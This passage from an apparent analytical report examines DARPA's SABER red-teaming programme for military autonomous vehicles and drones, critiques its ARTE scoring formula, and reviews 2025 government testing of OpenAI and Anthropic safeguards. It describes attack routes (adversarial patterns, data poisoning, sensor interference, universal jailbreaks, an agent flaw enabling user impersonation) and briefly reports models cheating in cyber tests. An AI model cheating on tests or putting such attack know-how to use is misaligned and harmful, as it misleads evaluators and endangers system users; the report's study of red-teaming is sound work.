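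The rule is demanding because the companies have to hand over the techniques that won them this contract, even though they may compete for other military contracts. DARPA told bidders it would consider whether their intellectual property terms would make it harder for the government to pass the technology on. The red team also gets a joint score, so a company whose technique contributed most to the result has no separate official figure to prove it.

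### One tool, from its maker to the test site and back

This example is invented, but its steps come from DARPA's call and the agency's answers to bidders. A company has developed a printing material that does not glare in sunlight, one of the technologies DARPA suggested. Patterns printed on it might fool a vehicle's cameras more reliably.

1. In its bid, the company explains how the material would help an attack to affect the vehicle's AI, what that would cost and how long it would take.
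2. After winning a contract, the company receives general information about the vehicle. It tries the material on a substitute system. The government team may lend it one, but DARPA advised bidders to plan on using their own.
3. The company gives the material and its printing method to the integrator, who connects them to software that designs patterns. The software now has to allow for the colours that the material can reproduce.
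4. The government team decides where the pattern fits among the other attacks, with advice from the company.
5. At the test site, the government team puts the pattern in place. The company's engineers attend for the whole week and can make adjustments.
6. The government team compares the vehicle's average speed with and without the attack. It also records the time and cost, which count towards SABER's score, AI Red Team Effectiveness (ARTE).
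7. The government team tells the company and the integrator what happened. Perhaps the pattern worked at noon but not at dusk. The company changes the material, the integrator updates the software and the government team revises its tactics. They then have two or three months until the next experiment.

TrojAI's sealed test gave teams little more than a score. SABER's toolmakers can watch their tools fail and talk to the people who used them, so they should be able to fix faults much faster.

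SABER's tools may also work mainly on one vehicle, because the red team will spend nine months on the same kind of vehicle. Some TrojAI detectors similarly worked mainly on one round's models. Testing the finished tools on a vehicle the toolmakers had never studied would be a fair check, but DARPA's plan doesn't include such a test.

The second exercise, on drones, is a partial substitute. Bastian argued that the ground vehicle and the drone differ enough in viewpoint, sensors and movement that tactics developed on both should apply to new systems. But each exercise begins with a baseline experiment that uses only existing tools, and DARPA did not specify whether these would include the tools from the ground-vehicle exercise. The drone baseline will show how well those tools carry over only if it includes them.

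### Who may take part and what they may publish

Everyone who attends an exercise needs a security clearance at secret level or higher. A lead contractor must be a US organisation with at least three cleared US citizens among its key managers. DARPA told bidders that the lead contractor must also be able to store secret material before it receives a contract. US permanent residents can do unclassified research if the contractor keeps them away from classified work. When one bidder proposed using a large, scattered group of outside testers, DARPA replied that this would be difficult because the red-teaming would take place on site.

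DARPA also ruled techniques classified above secret out of scope, although bidders could mention their experience with them. Even if a test finds no serious weakness, an attacker using such techniques might still find one.

Contractors need DARPA's approval before they publish anything from the programme. The restriction is easy to justify, because a working attack on a vehicle that soldiers may soon use is more dangerous than an attack on a laboratory model. But outsiders who read published work exposed weak defences before GARD and faults in TrojAI's own tests, and the restriction removes that check. If SABER's evaluators make a similar mistake, only people inside the programme will be able to notice.

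The restrictions probably also discourage applications from university researchers who rely on publishing or have foreign students in their research groups. DARPA allows universities to join as subcontractors and set no quotas for companies or academics, but the three contractors whose awards are public are all companies.

### How much the attackers know

DARPA's call for proposals describes a red team that starts outside the system and has to obtain whatever access it needs. Before they attack, the testers get no passwords, no back doors installed for them in the sensors, and no copy of the model's internal settings.

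In a broader answer to bidders about three weeks later, DARPA said the experiments would cover white-box, gray-box, black-box and hidden-box access. The red team would receive different amounts of information so that the testers could study the effect. DARPA did not explain how white-box tests fit with its promise in the call to withhold the model. The red team might steal the model during one experiment and use what it learned in the next, or DARPA might give the team more information for certain tests.

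Varying the red team's access is sensible. If an attack slows the vehicle badly when the red team has the model but barely affects it otherwise, the owner learns that the model is worth protecting. But the comparison works only if the attackers lack the information being withheld, and SABER's organisation makes this hard to guarantee. The government team plans the exercises, so some of its members must know a lot about the vehicle. It also leads on tactics, and the red team's rule is to share everything. A hidden-box test would require the planners to withhold facts from colleagues who are choosing where and how to attack. Using separate staff for planning and tactics could make this possible, but DARPA has not published any rule that requires it.

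The attackers also cannot confer with the system owner during a test. A bidder asked whether attack teams could track the vehicle in real time, or study it between runs, and adjust their attacks. DARPA replied that the red team would learn from the assessments but that there would be no "back-and-forth with the Blue Team". This keeps the owner from giving hints and makes the test more like a real attack, since an enemy would have to work out from a distance whether an attack had succeeded.

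Poisoning attacks still depend on the owner training a model on the tampered data. When a bidder asked whether the owner would definitely do so, DARPA did not guarantee it for any particular attack, but promised to test this kind of attack in some way. A poisoning attack could therefore fail because the owner caught it, because it was badly made, or because the owner never used the data. The evaluators would need to record which happened, because only the first is evidence of a secure system.

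### Nobody in SABER has the job of fixing the systems

DARPA told bidders it was interested in assessing vulnerability, not in defence. Making the vehicles and drones more robust is out of scope, but the red team will share its findings with their owners.

DARPA's announcement of SABER cited a NIST definition in which a red team shows both the effects of successful attacks and what works for the defenders. SABER is set up mainly to show the effects of attacks. Its experiments could also reveal that an existing safeguard stopped an attack, and DARPA plans to study how hard the attacks are to detect. But no SABER contractor has the job of developing remedies for serious weaknesses the red team finds, and remedies don't count towards the programme's score.

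A narrow scope has advantages. DARPA told bidders that SABER was fast-moving and had a limited budget, and defending two different machines could easily use up most of the money. The owners also know their systems best and have their own contracts to improve them.

Repairs by the vehicle's owner could complicate the measurements. If the red team reports a weakness in August and the owner repairs it before the November experiment, the attack will fail, and the red team's score may drop even though its tools have improved. If the evaluators keep testing the old version of the vehicle, the scores stay comparable, but the red team spends months attacking a machine that nobody intends to use. DARPA has not said publicly which version it prefers to test. Testing both would answer more questions but require more runs in an already short week.

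### Can the government team grade its own attacks?

GARD barred companies with defence contracts from building its testbed, but SABER has no comparable barrier between attacking and scoring. A critic could argue as follows:

1. The government team leads on tactics and uses the tools against the vehicle.
2. The same team assesses what the attacks achieved.
3. The score largely reflects how well that team attacked.
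4. People who score their own work tend to make choices that favour it, even when they are honest.
5. SABER's scores are therefore not independent, and they are likely to make the red team look more effective than it is.

DARPA's documents directly support the first two premises. Bastian's slides list using the tools and measuring their effect as a single role. The government team will probably include several organisations, so one could do the attacking and another the scoring, but DARPA has not said they will divide the work this way.

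DARPA confirms the third premise in its call, where it writes that ARTE "more directly measures the performance of TT3" than the contractors' performance. It later told bidders that the score applies to the whole red team. This spreads the credit but does not improve independence, because it gives the contractors the same interest in a high score as the government team.

The fourth premise depends on how much room the scorers have for judgement. A ground vehicle's speed leaves little room, because anyone with a stopwatch and a map can check it and the vehicle's owner will have its own records. A drone's mission requires more judgement, because someone has to decide whether a reconnaissance flight that returned with half its pictures was a success. The government team can also influence a result before anything is measured, by choosing the route, the weather and the time of day. It may have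 to decide whether to discard a run in which the vehicle broke down for an unrelated reason. The rules for putting time and cost on a common scale depend on the results of the baseline experiment, so the evaluators will already have seen some scores when they settle the rules.

The conclusion about independence is right, but the direction of the bias is less simple than the critic suggests. DARPA judges progress by how far the score rises above the first experiment in each exercise, so a red team that wanted to look good would benefit from a weak start as well as a strong finish. The government team runs the first experiment using only existing tools. If the team performs poorly, the vehicle will at first seem safer than it is, and the new tools will later seem to make a larger difference.

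This can happen without any dishonesty. By the fourth experiment, the same people will have spent about eight months learning to attack this vehicle, and they would probably do better even with their original tools. Bastian hypothesised that a red team with the new techniques assesses systems more effectively than one without them, but the rise in the score combines the effects of the tools and of practice. The government team could separate the two effects by using the original tools again in the last experiment.

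There is also pressure to understate how well attacks work. The Pentagon wants to use these vehicles and drones, and Bastian told SIGNAL Media that the Army needed to be able to trust them before deploying them at scale. The system owners are also government contractors. An evaluator in the same department might be reluctant to report that a favoured vehicle is easy to stop. This incentive is less direct than the wish to see one's own attack succeed, but the resulting error would be more dangerous because soldiers might rely on a vehicle that an enemy could disable.

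SABER's design allows a fairly good reply to the critic. A defence team that grades itself can report a false success by missing the attack that works, but a red team has to demonstrate a working attack. If the vehicle slows from 30 kilometres an hour to 10 when the attack begins and returns to 30 when it ends, the attackers have shown a real weakness, whoever measured it. They may have chosen easy conditions, but a reader who knows the conditions can allow for that.

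Combining the roles also lets the people who used a tool tell its maker within days why it failed. A separate scoring team would need its own cleared staff, who would have to learn enough about hacking, electronic warfare and AI to judge whether a test was fair. Because DARPA aims to develop a red team rather than certify a particular vehicle, it can reasonably give up some independence for faster learning.

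The reply is more convincing for individual results than for the overall score. A report that a certain attack stopped a certain vehicle is useful evidence even when it comes from the attackers. A claim that the red team became 40% more effective depends on the baseline, the conditions and how time and cost are treated, and the government team influences all of these. If the Pentagon later uses SABER's methods to decide whether a vehicle is safe to deploy, the case for a separate scorer becomes much stronger.

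The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees the Pentagon's testing of weapons in realistic conditions, would be a suitable outside checker of SABER's scores. SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* lists it among SABER's partners, along with US Cyber Command and the National Security Agency. DARPA has named the office as an intended user of SABER's results, but has not publicly assigned it to check the scores.

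### Two exercises, eight experiments

DARPA planned a single 24-month programme. The table sets out its stages. DARPA has not published calendar dates for them, so the dates shown are estimates counted from 1 February 2026, when the first known contracts began.

| Programme months | Stage | Estimated dates |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Planning and early development | February to May 2026 |
| 5–13 | Exercise 1, on ground vehicles | June 2026 to February 2027 |
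| 14–22 | Exercise 2, on drones | March to November 2027 |
| 23–24 | Final documents and handover | December 2027 to January 2028 |

Each exercise includes four experiments of about a week each, in its first, third, sixth and ninth months. In the ground-vehicle exercise, the red team tries to slow a vehicle navigating autonomously to a destination. In the drone exercise, it tries to stop drones from completing missions such as reconnaissance or a strike. DARPA told bidders to budget for four trips to Seattle and four to West Point, New York, and to assume that the first exercise would be on the West Coast.

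The contractors work at their own sites between experiments. For the experiments, the government team supplies a shared network and computers, including a working copy of the kind of system that collects data and retrains the vehicle's AI. The red team can therefore attack the process that produces the model as well as the finished vehicle.

DARPA expected little or nothing from the contractors at the first experiment, which is mainly for measuring the baseline. Toolmakers then have about two months before the second experiment to turn an idea into something the government team can use outdoors, which is fast for this kind of research. The short gap favours techniques that are already partly developed, and DARPA said in its call that it wanted bidders to build on mature technology. More original attacks may have to wait for later experiments or may not appear at all.

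### The contractors known by December 2026

In March 2025, DARPA told bidders to expect a start in early November, but the first known contracts began about three months later.

| Lead contractor | Value | Known role |
|---|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin Advanced Technology Laboratories, New Jersey | $4,699,075 | Techniques for assessing military AI |
| BAE Systems, New Hampshire | $3,888,370 | Techniques for assessing military AI |
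| Kitware, New York | $4 million | Physical attack techniques |

The three awards total about $12.6 million. HigherGov (2026), a database of government contracts, gives the Lockheed Martin figure, and HigherGov's *HR001126CE030* (2026) covers the BAE contract. Both contracts run from 1 February 2026 to 31 January 2028. DARPA received 51 bids.

BAE has a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract, under which DARPA pays its costs plus a profit agreed in advance. The fee does not rise with the red team's score, so BAE has less financial reason to exaggerate its results than the critic's argument might suggest. It would still want a good record when it bids for later work.

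Kitware (2026) announced its two-year award on 4 May. The company is leading work on physical attacks and will take part in the field tests, a role that matches that of an attack team. Its partner, Scientific Systems Company, specialises in autonomous machines.

The other two roles are less certain. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported that both companies would develop physical, AI, cyber and electronic-warfare techniques. That sounds like attack work, but the wording closely follows DARPA's description of the whole programme. One of the two companies could therefore be the integrator, or the integrator could be a company whose award is not public. The magazine noted in March that DARPA might award more contracts, and Kitware's announcement followed in May.

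As of early December 2026, DARPA does not appear to have named the integrator, the members of the government team or the system owners. No awards beyond these three seem to be public. If the programme kept to its estimated dates, the red team attacked the ground vehicle in June, August and November, but DARPA has not published results or confirmed that those experiments took place.

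## SABER's common toolkit and how its success is scored

SABER's attack teams may deliver tools as different as a printing process, a program for getting into a database and a device that interferes with a sensor. The government team has to use them together on one vehicle in a test lasting about a week. DARPA therefore pays the integrator to combine them in a common toolkit, and judges the whole red team by a single score, AI Red Team Effectiveness (ARTE).

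### Why one team has the integration contract

DARPA explains in its call for proposals that the attack tools will be so varied that the government team needs a unified framework to explore the options efficiently. It planned only one award for this work and did not explain why. Two integrators would probably have produced two toolkits, and every attack team would have had to adapt its tools to both.

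Each attack team knows only its own tool well, and if the teams had connected the tools themselves, nobody would have been responsible for making the whole set work. Connecting tools also takes time away from using them. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) reports that red-team operators spend more time connecting attacks and scoring software than looking for weaknesses. Those operators work entirely in software, while SABER's integrator also has to deal with printers, radio equipment and weather.

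The vehicles' sensors are another reason for central planning. The ground vehicle will probably carry optical and thermal cameras, satellite positioning, radar, and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. A technique that fools only the optical camera may achieve little if the other sensors still detect the obstacle. DARPA told bidders that the red team would need to consider effects on several sensors, so techniques from different companies may have to work at the same time.

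As in GARD, relying on one integrator means that a badly adapted attack may go unnoticed. DARPA told attack teams to plan on the integrator and the government team delivering their attacks, but added that it would probably help if the teams could also deliver them themselves. That could partly reduce the risk.

### What the framework has to do

DARPA separates an attack's *effect*, what goes wrong in the AI, from its *vector*, the route by which the attacker causes it. A vision model might miss an obstacle because someone changed the surroundings, altered the model or interfered with a sensor. The effect is the same in each case, but the attacker needs different tools and information for each route.

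| Kind of tool | What it acts on | What the framework would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | The surroundings that the sensors record | Viewing angle, light and the limits of the printed material |
| Digital | The model's inputs | How the model, or a substitute for it, responds |
| Cyber | Databases, models and the software around them | What access the red team has gained |
| Electronic warfare | Sensors and their signals | Which sensors the system has and how it combines them |

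IBM's ART library could give its attacks a common interface because they were all software that acted on a model's inputs. SABER's tools have much less in common. The call sets the integrator four main tasks:

- It must join systems whose makers never intended them to work together.
- It must accept new techniques from the government team, which does its own research, as well as from the attack teams.
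- It must design each attack for the vector that will carry it and the place where the red team will use it.
- It must work with very little information about the target and use more as it arrives.

Because of the third task, DARPA expects the integrator to contribute new attack methods. Most existing methods do not account for how the attack will reach the system.

The last task arises because the red team works from outside the system. At first, the framework may have only a general description of the vehicle, so it has to design attacks using a substitute model. If a cyber tool later obtains a copy of the real model, the framework should use it to improve the physical and digital attacks. One company's success would then make another company's technique more effective, which helps the red team but makes it harder to assign credit.

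### Software that recommends which tools to use

Bastian described a more ambitious long-term goal to bidders. A tester would enter information about an AI-enabled system, and an AI agent would recommend techniques and tools to use against it. The red team would run the test and use the results to refine its tactics. Researchers would learn where the tools fell short, and new tools would join the kit.

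In January 2025, before it opened SABER to bids, DARPA asked companies and researchers for ideas on a red-teaming framework and an "autonomous toolkit", ExecutiveGov reported. But the integrator's tasks in the call do not include building the agent that recommends vectors. When a bidder asked who should work on choosing the best vector, DARPA said this probably suited the attack teams and would inform the others. It is unclear which contractor, if any, has to deliver the agent.

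Automation is already practical for some kinds of red teaming. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* describes an agent that turns a tester's plain-language goals into attacks on a language model, cutting weeks of work to hours. The agent gets plenty of feedback, because a language model can answer thousands of prompts in that time. SABER's agent would have only eight experiments to learn from, each a week long, on two kinds of machine. It could easily learn what works on those two and give poor advice about a third kind.

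Bastian compared the agent with choosing attacks at random, which is a low standard because experienced testers do not choose that way. A better test would give the agent and several experts the same description of an unfamiliar system, then try the attacks each recommended. The agent would be useful even if it only matched the experts, because the Pentagon has few of them.

### The bodies meant to inherit the toolkit

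In March 2025, DARPA named three intended recipients and said that there could be others:

- The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation oversees realistic testing of weapons.
- The Threat Systems Management Office, part of the Army's organisation for simulation and training equipment, provides mock enemy systems for tests.
- US Cyber Command runs military operations in computer networks.

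These bodies may want different things from the same toolkit. An office that oversees tests needs to compare results across systems, so it would want stable tools and fixed procedures, while a red team would want new techniques as soon as they work. DARPA told bidders that it was focusing heavily on novelty and that repeatability also mattered.

The toolkit will also need updating after SABER ends, and DARPA has not announced a budget for this. GARD's testbed, Armory, lost most of its users when GARD ended. SABER named its recipients before work began, which should help, but a recipient's collection of attacks would soon be outdated if it could not pay engineers to maintain it.

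### How ARTE works

The call defines the score as:

ARTE = 1 / (aP + bT + cC)

- P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. If a vehicle averages 30 kilometres an hour normally and 24 under attack, P is 0.8. (GARD used the same letter for something else.)
- T is the time it takes to generate and deliver the attack, converted to a scale from 0 to 1.
- C is the cost of doing so, on the same kind of scale.
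- The weights a, b and c set the importance of each quantity and add up to one.

The red team wants P, T and C to be low, which makes the score high. The lowest possible score is 1, and there is no upper limit.

DARPA expects the score to exceed each exercise's baseline by 10% at month 3, 20% at month 6 and 40% at month 9. Bastian's slides label the 20% figure a "metric" and the other two "goals", which may mean only the 20% figure is a firm requirement.

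DARPA has not published its weights or any scores, so the figures here are invented. Suppose the weights are 0.6 for performance, 0.2 for time and 0.2 for cost. In the first experiment, P is 0.8 and both T and C are 0.5. The weighted sum is 0.48 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.68, so ARTE is 1/0.68, or about 1.47.

| Result | P | T + C | ARTE | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.47 | Baseline |
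| Same damage, but faster and cheaper | 0.80 | 0.43 | 1.76 | +20% |
| More damage for the same time and cost | 0.48 | 1.00 | 2.06 | +40% |

The red team can therefore meet the 20% target without slowing the vehicle any further if it cuts combined time and cost by more than half. To reach 40% with time and cost unchanged, it has to slow the vehicle to about 14 kilometres an hour. Cutting only time and cost would hardly be enough for the 40% target, because T and C together would have to fall to about 0.03.

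Counting time and cost makes sense. An attack that takes six months to prepare may not matter much if the owner updates the vehicle's software every month, and a cheap attack that an enemy can repeat may be worse than an expensive one that works once. DARPA also wants the score to show several workable trade-offs between damage, time and cost, not a single best attack. But if the score includes all three, "20% more effective" could mean that the vehicle is in more danger, or that the red team did the same damage for less money.

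### Doing nothing can beat the baseline

If the red team stays at home, P is 1 and T and C are both 0. With the same weights, ARTE is 1/0.6, or 1.67. That is 13% above the baseline and enough to meet the month 3 target.

Nobody would report this as a successful attack, but a less extreme version could happen. If the red team replaced its original attack with one that slowed the vehicle by only 5% and had T and C of 0.05 each, the score would rise by 15%, because the original attack's weighted T and C outweigh the damage it does.

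How serious this is depends on the weights. The next table uses the same first experiment throughout.

| Weights for P, T and C | Baseline ARTE | ARTE with no attack | T + C needed for 20%, with P unchanged | P needed for 40%, with T and C unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 1.67 | 3.00 | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 1.47 | 1.67 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.35 | 1.25 | Impossible | 0.54 |

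With equal weights, making no attack scores 80% better than the baseline. With a weight of 0.8 on performance, the original attack scores better than no attack, and the red team cannot reach 20% without doing more damage. If time and cost carry equal weights, this happens only when the weight on performance is above about 0.71.

DARPA could avoid the problem by requiring a minimum amount of damage before an attack counts. It could also publish P, T and C beside the score. Either way, it should fix the weights before the first experiment, because anyone who has seen the results can work out which weights would make later gains look larger. The call allows different weights in the two exercises because the military will use the vehicles and drones differently. That is reasonable, but it means nobody should compare the two exercises' ARTE scores.

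### Other ways to move the score

The scales for time and cost, which DARPA plans to set after each baseline experiment, matter as much as the weights. If the red team cuts an attack's time from five hours to two and changes nothing else, ARTE rises by almost 10% when 10 hours counts as 1 on the scale, and by 2% when 50 hours does.

DARPA also has to decide what to include in the cost. It told bidders that it would measure computing resources and that spending on research and development would shape the score. But a tool may be expensive to develop and cheap to use. A toolkit will look like a waste of money if the evaluators charge its whole development cost to the first attack, but cheap if they spread that cost over 100 expected uses. This choice especially affects how the integrator's contribution is scored, since its work costs money early on and saves time later.

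Bastian's slides describe experiments in increasingly difficult terrain, so the test conditions will change too. Because P is a ratio, it corrects for the vehicle being slower on rough ground, but not for it also being easier to disrupt there. If the attack that slowed the vehicle from 30 to 24 kilometres an hour on a good track slows it from 12 to 8 on a bad one, P falls from 0.80 to 0.67 and ARTE rises by 13%, even though the attack is the same.

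The call bases P on the system's performance with and without an attack, which for the drone exercise would mean mission success rates. A table in Bastian's slides instead pairs the normal success rate with the *failure* rate under attack. Taken literally, the table would make P rise as more missions failed, so better attacks would get lower scores. The slides define P correctly elsewhere, so the table is probably a mistake, but the evaluators will need to use the call's definition.

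A successful first exercise could also make the second one look worse. If the red team uses its ground-vehicle tools in the drone baseline and they work well, the team will start with a high score and have more trouble raising it by 40% than if the tools had worked only on the ground vehicle.

ARTE also omits stealth. If P, T and C are the same, an attack that the vehicle's operators spot at once gets the same score as one they never notice.

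### Is 1/ARTE a measure of risk?

Bastian's slides describe 1/ARTE as "a proxy measure for operational security risk", but this appears to be backwards. If the red team in the example met its 40% target, 1/ARTE would fall from 0.68 to 0.49. By this measure, the vehicle's risk would have dropped by more than a quarter because the red team had become better at attacking it.

The quantity 1/ARTE is more like a measure of resistance, since it is high when attacks do little damage, take a long time or cost a lot. Bastian may have meant that risk rises as 1/ARTE falls, or may have meant to use ARTE itself.

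ARTE would at least move in the right direction, but it is not a good measure of risk either. If the owner has not changed the vehicle between months 1 and 9, the red team has only learned more about a danger that was there from the start, and the vehicle has not become 40% more dangerous to use. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), a paper on red-teaming generative AI, examines when attack success rates can measure a system's safety or an attack's efficacy. ARTE has the same difficulty separating the two. Evaluators need to keep the vehicle the same to measure the red team's progress, and keep the red team, its tools and its preparation time the same to compare the safety of two vehicles.

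Risk also depends on how likely an enemy is to attack and what happens if the attack works. Bastian told SIGNAL Media that self-driving vehicles could deliver supplies or evacuate casualties. An attack that halves a vehicle's speed gives the same P for both tasks, but a casualty could die because of the delay.

### Who earned the improvement?

One sensible reason to give the whole red team a single score is that a company with its own score might hold back a technique that would help another company.

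But these scores don't show what caused an improvement. If P falls from 0.80 to 0.61 and ARTE meets the 20% target, the attack team may have designed a better pattern, the integrator's software may have preserved more of its effect outdoors, or the government team may have found a better place to put it. Similarly, T may fall because the toolkit is better or because the user is more practised.

The shared score probably has little effect on what Lockheed Martin and BAE earn, because both have fixed-fee contracts, for which DARPA's call sets a fee range of 8.6% to 9.6%. The harder problem comes after SABER, when the Pentagon has to decide which tools to keep and which skills to pay for. If most of the improvement came from experienced users, buying the toolkit without them would be a mistake.

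### Measurements that would separate the contributions

In his slides, Bastian promises a "design of experiments" approach, like the one NIST used to build TrojAI's first round. The factors he lists are features of the vehicle and drone, such as their sensors and movement. The government team could apply the same method to the red team's work.

In the last experiment, for example, the same users could try the original and new techniques on the same route, with and without the toolkit. These results are invented and use the earlier weights.

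| Techniques | How the team uses them | P | T | C | ARTE | 1/ARTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Separately | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.47 | 0.68 |
| New | Separately | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.79 | 0.56 |
| Original | Through the toolkit | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.61 | 0.62 |
| New | Through the toolkit | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.50 |

The new techniques alone raise ARTE by 21% and the toolkit alone by 10%, but together they raise it by 36%. These percentages don't add up because ARTE is a reciprocal, but the reductions in the last column do. The techniques reduce that column's value by 0.12 and the toolkit reduces it by 0.06, so in this case two thirds of the improvement came from the techniques and one third from the toolkit.

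The toolkit might make possible an attack that no company could carry out alone. The combined gain would then be larger than the sum of the two separate gains. The evaluators should report the excess as a joint result, since any division of it would be arbitrary.

Two easier measurements would help explain the totals. The integrator could record each technique's effect before and after integration, under the same conditions, to show whether the software weakens it. The government team could log the hours spent preparing, adapting and placing each attack, because a single figure for T does not show which step became faster.

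DARPA could measure how much the users' skill contributes to SABER's results by giving the finished toolkit to a second team, perhaps from the Threat Systems Management Office, and having both teams attack the same vehicle. The second team would get the manual and ordinary training, but no help from the toolmakers. If it did nearly as well as SABER's own team, the toolkit would account for most of the results. If it did much worse, recipients would need SABER's people or longer training as well as the software.

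All this would take up scarce test time. Four combinations with five runs each make 20 runs, before any repeats for bad weather or breakdowns, and each experiment lasts about a week. The government team could do the full comparison once per exercise, at month 9, and use a simulator or a substitute vehicle for the rest. The trial with a second team should use the real vehicle, because the Pentagon wants a toolkit that other people can use in the field.

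## Government testers and AI companies, 2023 to 2026

SABER's red team attacks machines built under government contracts. Commercial chatbots and AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own, such as browsing the web or writing software) instead belong to companies that can refuse a government test. These companies also build the safeguards, so each is both system owner and defence team. A government institute acts as the attack team under a voluntary agreement.

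OpenAI says it has supported outside tests of early model versions since GPT-4, which it launched in 2023. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute late that year, and by February 2024 the institute had begun testing models before their release, according to its progress report. A similar US institute, part of NIST, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 that gave it access to new models before and after release, according to Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024). By the end of that year, the two institutes had published joint tests of one model from each company. In 2025 the British institute became the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

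| Job | Who does it |
|---|---|
| System owner | The AI company |
| Defence team | The same company |
| Attack team | AISI or CAISI |
| Integrator | Nobody in particular. The company prepares special versions of its system and the institute brings its own tools |
| Scorer | The institute shows that an attack works, and the company decides what to do about it |

Nobody here is a neutral referee. The institutes have no product to protect, but they need the companies' cooperation to keep testing.

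### What the companies handed over in 2025

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI described this work in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI*, and Anthropic described it in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*.

| | OpenAI and CAISI | OpenAI and AISI | Anthropic and both institutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user | Safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 | Constitutional Classifiers, programs that screen conversations with Claude models |
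| Access | An early version, then the released product | Prototype safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, internal policies and the reasoning of the monitoring models | Early versions, models with no, some or all safeguards, design documents, known weaknesses and the classifiers' scores |
| Findings | Two new security flaws | More than a dozen detailed reports | A range of weaknesses, before and after release |
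| Time to fix | One business day | Not given | Not given |

Neither company lists its models' internal settings among the things it shared, so this was gray-box testing, though with generous access. OpenAI, for example, stopped its system from banning AISI's accounts.

This much access saves time. When an attack on a complete system fails, the tester may not know which safeguard stopped it. Switching some safeguards off lets the tester examine the rest separately. But the results are then a poor guide to how often criminals would succeed. OpenAI acknowledged that an attacker without AISI's access and skill would have had much more trouble finding some of the failures AISI found.

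AISI's work with OpenAI began in May 2025 and continued through the release of GPT-5 in August. AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI attacked it again. The teams met about once a week. Anthropic kept in daily contact with its testers at critical times, while defence teams in TrojAI's sealed test learned little more than their score. SABER's sharing rule covers only the red team.

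The attacks were adaptive, but a defence improved over many rounds against the same attackers may still become specialised in stopping them. OpenAI, for instance, improved its monitoring and measured the improvement with a set of universal jailbreaks that AISI had found. A jailbreak gets a model to give answers that its safeguards should block, and a universal jailbreak works for many different requests. A better result on AISI's set does not show how well the monitoring would stop jailbreaks found by others.

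### What the testers found

The two flaws CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent could, in certain circumstances, have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI at first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but its team of cybersecurity and AI agent specialists eventually developed an attack that worked about half the time. Either group might have missed it working alone, which is also why DARPA mixes skills in SABER.

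OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of hearing about it. That speed is probably a poor guide to other repairs, because programmers can often correct a software fault in an afternoon, while a classifier may need retraining and then a check that it has not started blocking harmless requests. AISI's reports led OpenAI to make several kinds of change, including correcting its products, enforcing its policies better and training its classifiers further. Anthropic patched some weaknesses, and after one universal jailbreak it redesigned its safeguards to remove the underlying problem as well as block that attack.

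By the end of the work with OpenAI, AISI considered the full set of safeguards substantially stronger. Universal jailbreaks were still possible, but developing one required sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, so OpenAI would probably have noticed a real attacker and banned the account. In February 2026, however, AISI announced an automated technique that produced universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

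### The defence team writes the public report

AISI and CAISI did not publish their own detailed results from this work. AISI said the aim was to inform governments about risks and help companies improve their security, and referred readers to the companies' posts. NIST did the same on CAISI's behalf.

Outside testers chose the attacks, a large improvement on the self-testing that was common before GARD, but the defence teams wrote the main public account of how well their defences had done. Both companies disclosed embarrassing failures, so their posts are more than advertising. However, the companies chose what to include, and a reader cannot tell how many attacks the testers tried, how serious most of the flaws were, or whether any remained open. CAISI's figure of about 50% is the only attack success rate in either post.

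The good reasons for withholding the details of a working attack apply less strongly to summary statistics. An institute could publish the number of serious flaws, the median time to repair them and the number still open without helping anyone exploit one.

The institutes publish more about what models can do. AISI has released its own results on the cybersecurity skills of several commercial models, and in 2026 it and CAISI jointly assessed Kimi K3, an open-weight model (one whose internal settings are public). These tests measure how much damage a model could help cause, whereas the 2025 collaborations measured how well a company's safeguards prevent that damage.

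### Inspect, AISI's shared testing software

AISI released Inspect, its framework for testing language models, as open-source software in April 2024. It plays much the same part as ART and Armory did in GARD. A test in Inspect has three main parts:

- The *dataset* contains the tasks, usually with correct answers or instructions for grading.
- The *solver* sets how the model works on them, including its instructions, its tools and the length of the conversation.
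- The *scorer* marks the result by comparing it with the answer or by asking another model to grade it.

Suppose a bank wants to know whether its chatbot ever reveals one customer's balance to another. The dataset might contain 200 requests from invented customers. The solver gives the chatbot a fake account database and lets each conversation run for five turns. The scorer then checks for balances that belong to somebody else. To test a different chatbot, the bank changes only the model.

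AISI has added other tools around this core. In August 2025 it released a sandboxing toolkit that lets testers run AI agents on isolated computers. Inspect Scout, released in early 2026, helps testers analyse transcripts, the records of everything an agent did. Transcripts matter because a scorer that checks only whether an agent found a hidden piece of data gives the same mark to an agent that cheated as to one that solved the problem. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all its tests of cyber capability. Using another model to grade the results also introduces errors, and AISI published a statistical method for estimating them in 2025.

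The tests come from several places. In November 2024 AISI opened Inspect Evals, a collection that began with dozens of tests. AISI runs it with two nonprofits, Arcadia Impact and Canada's Vector Institute, and outside researchers contribute to it. That same month AISI offered bounties for new tests and for software that helps models act as agents.

In June 2026 AISI released some of the research software behind its evaluations and kept the rest private. A public test loses value once developers can train a model on the answers, and AISI cannot publish a company's prototype safeguards. Outsiders can therefore use AISI's framework and repeat many of its tests, but not the safeguard tests of 2025.

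Inspect is less likely than Armory to be abandoned, because AISI needs it for its own daily work.

### A contest open to the public

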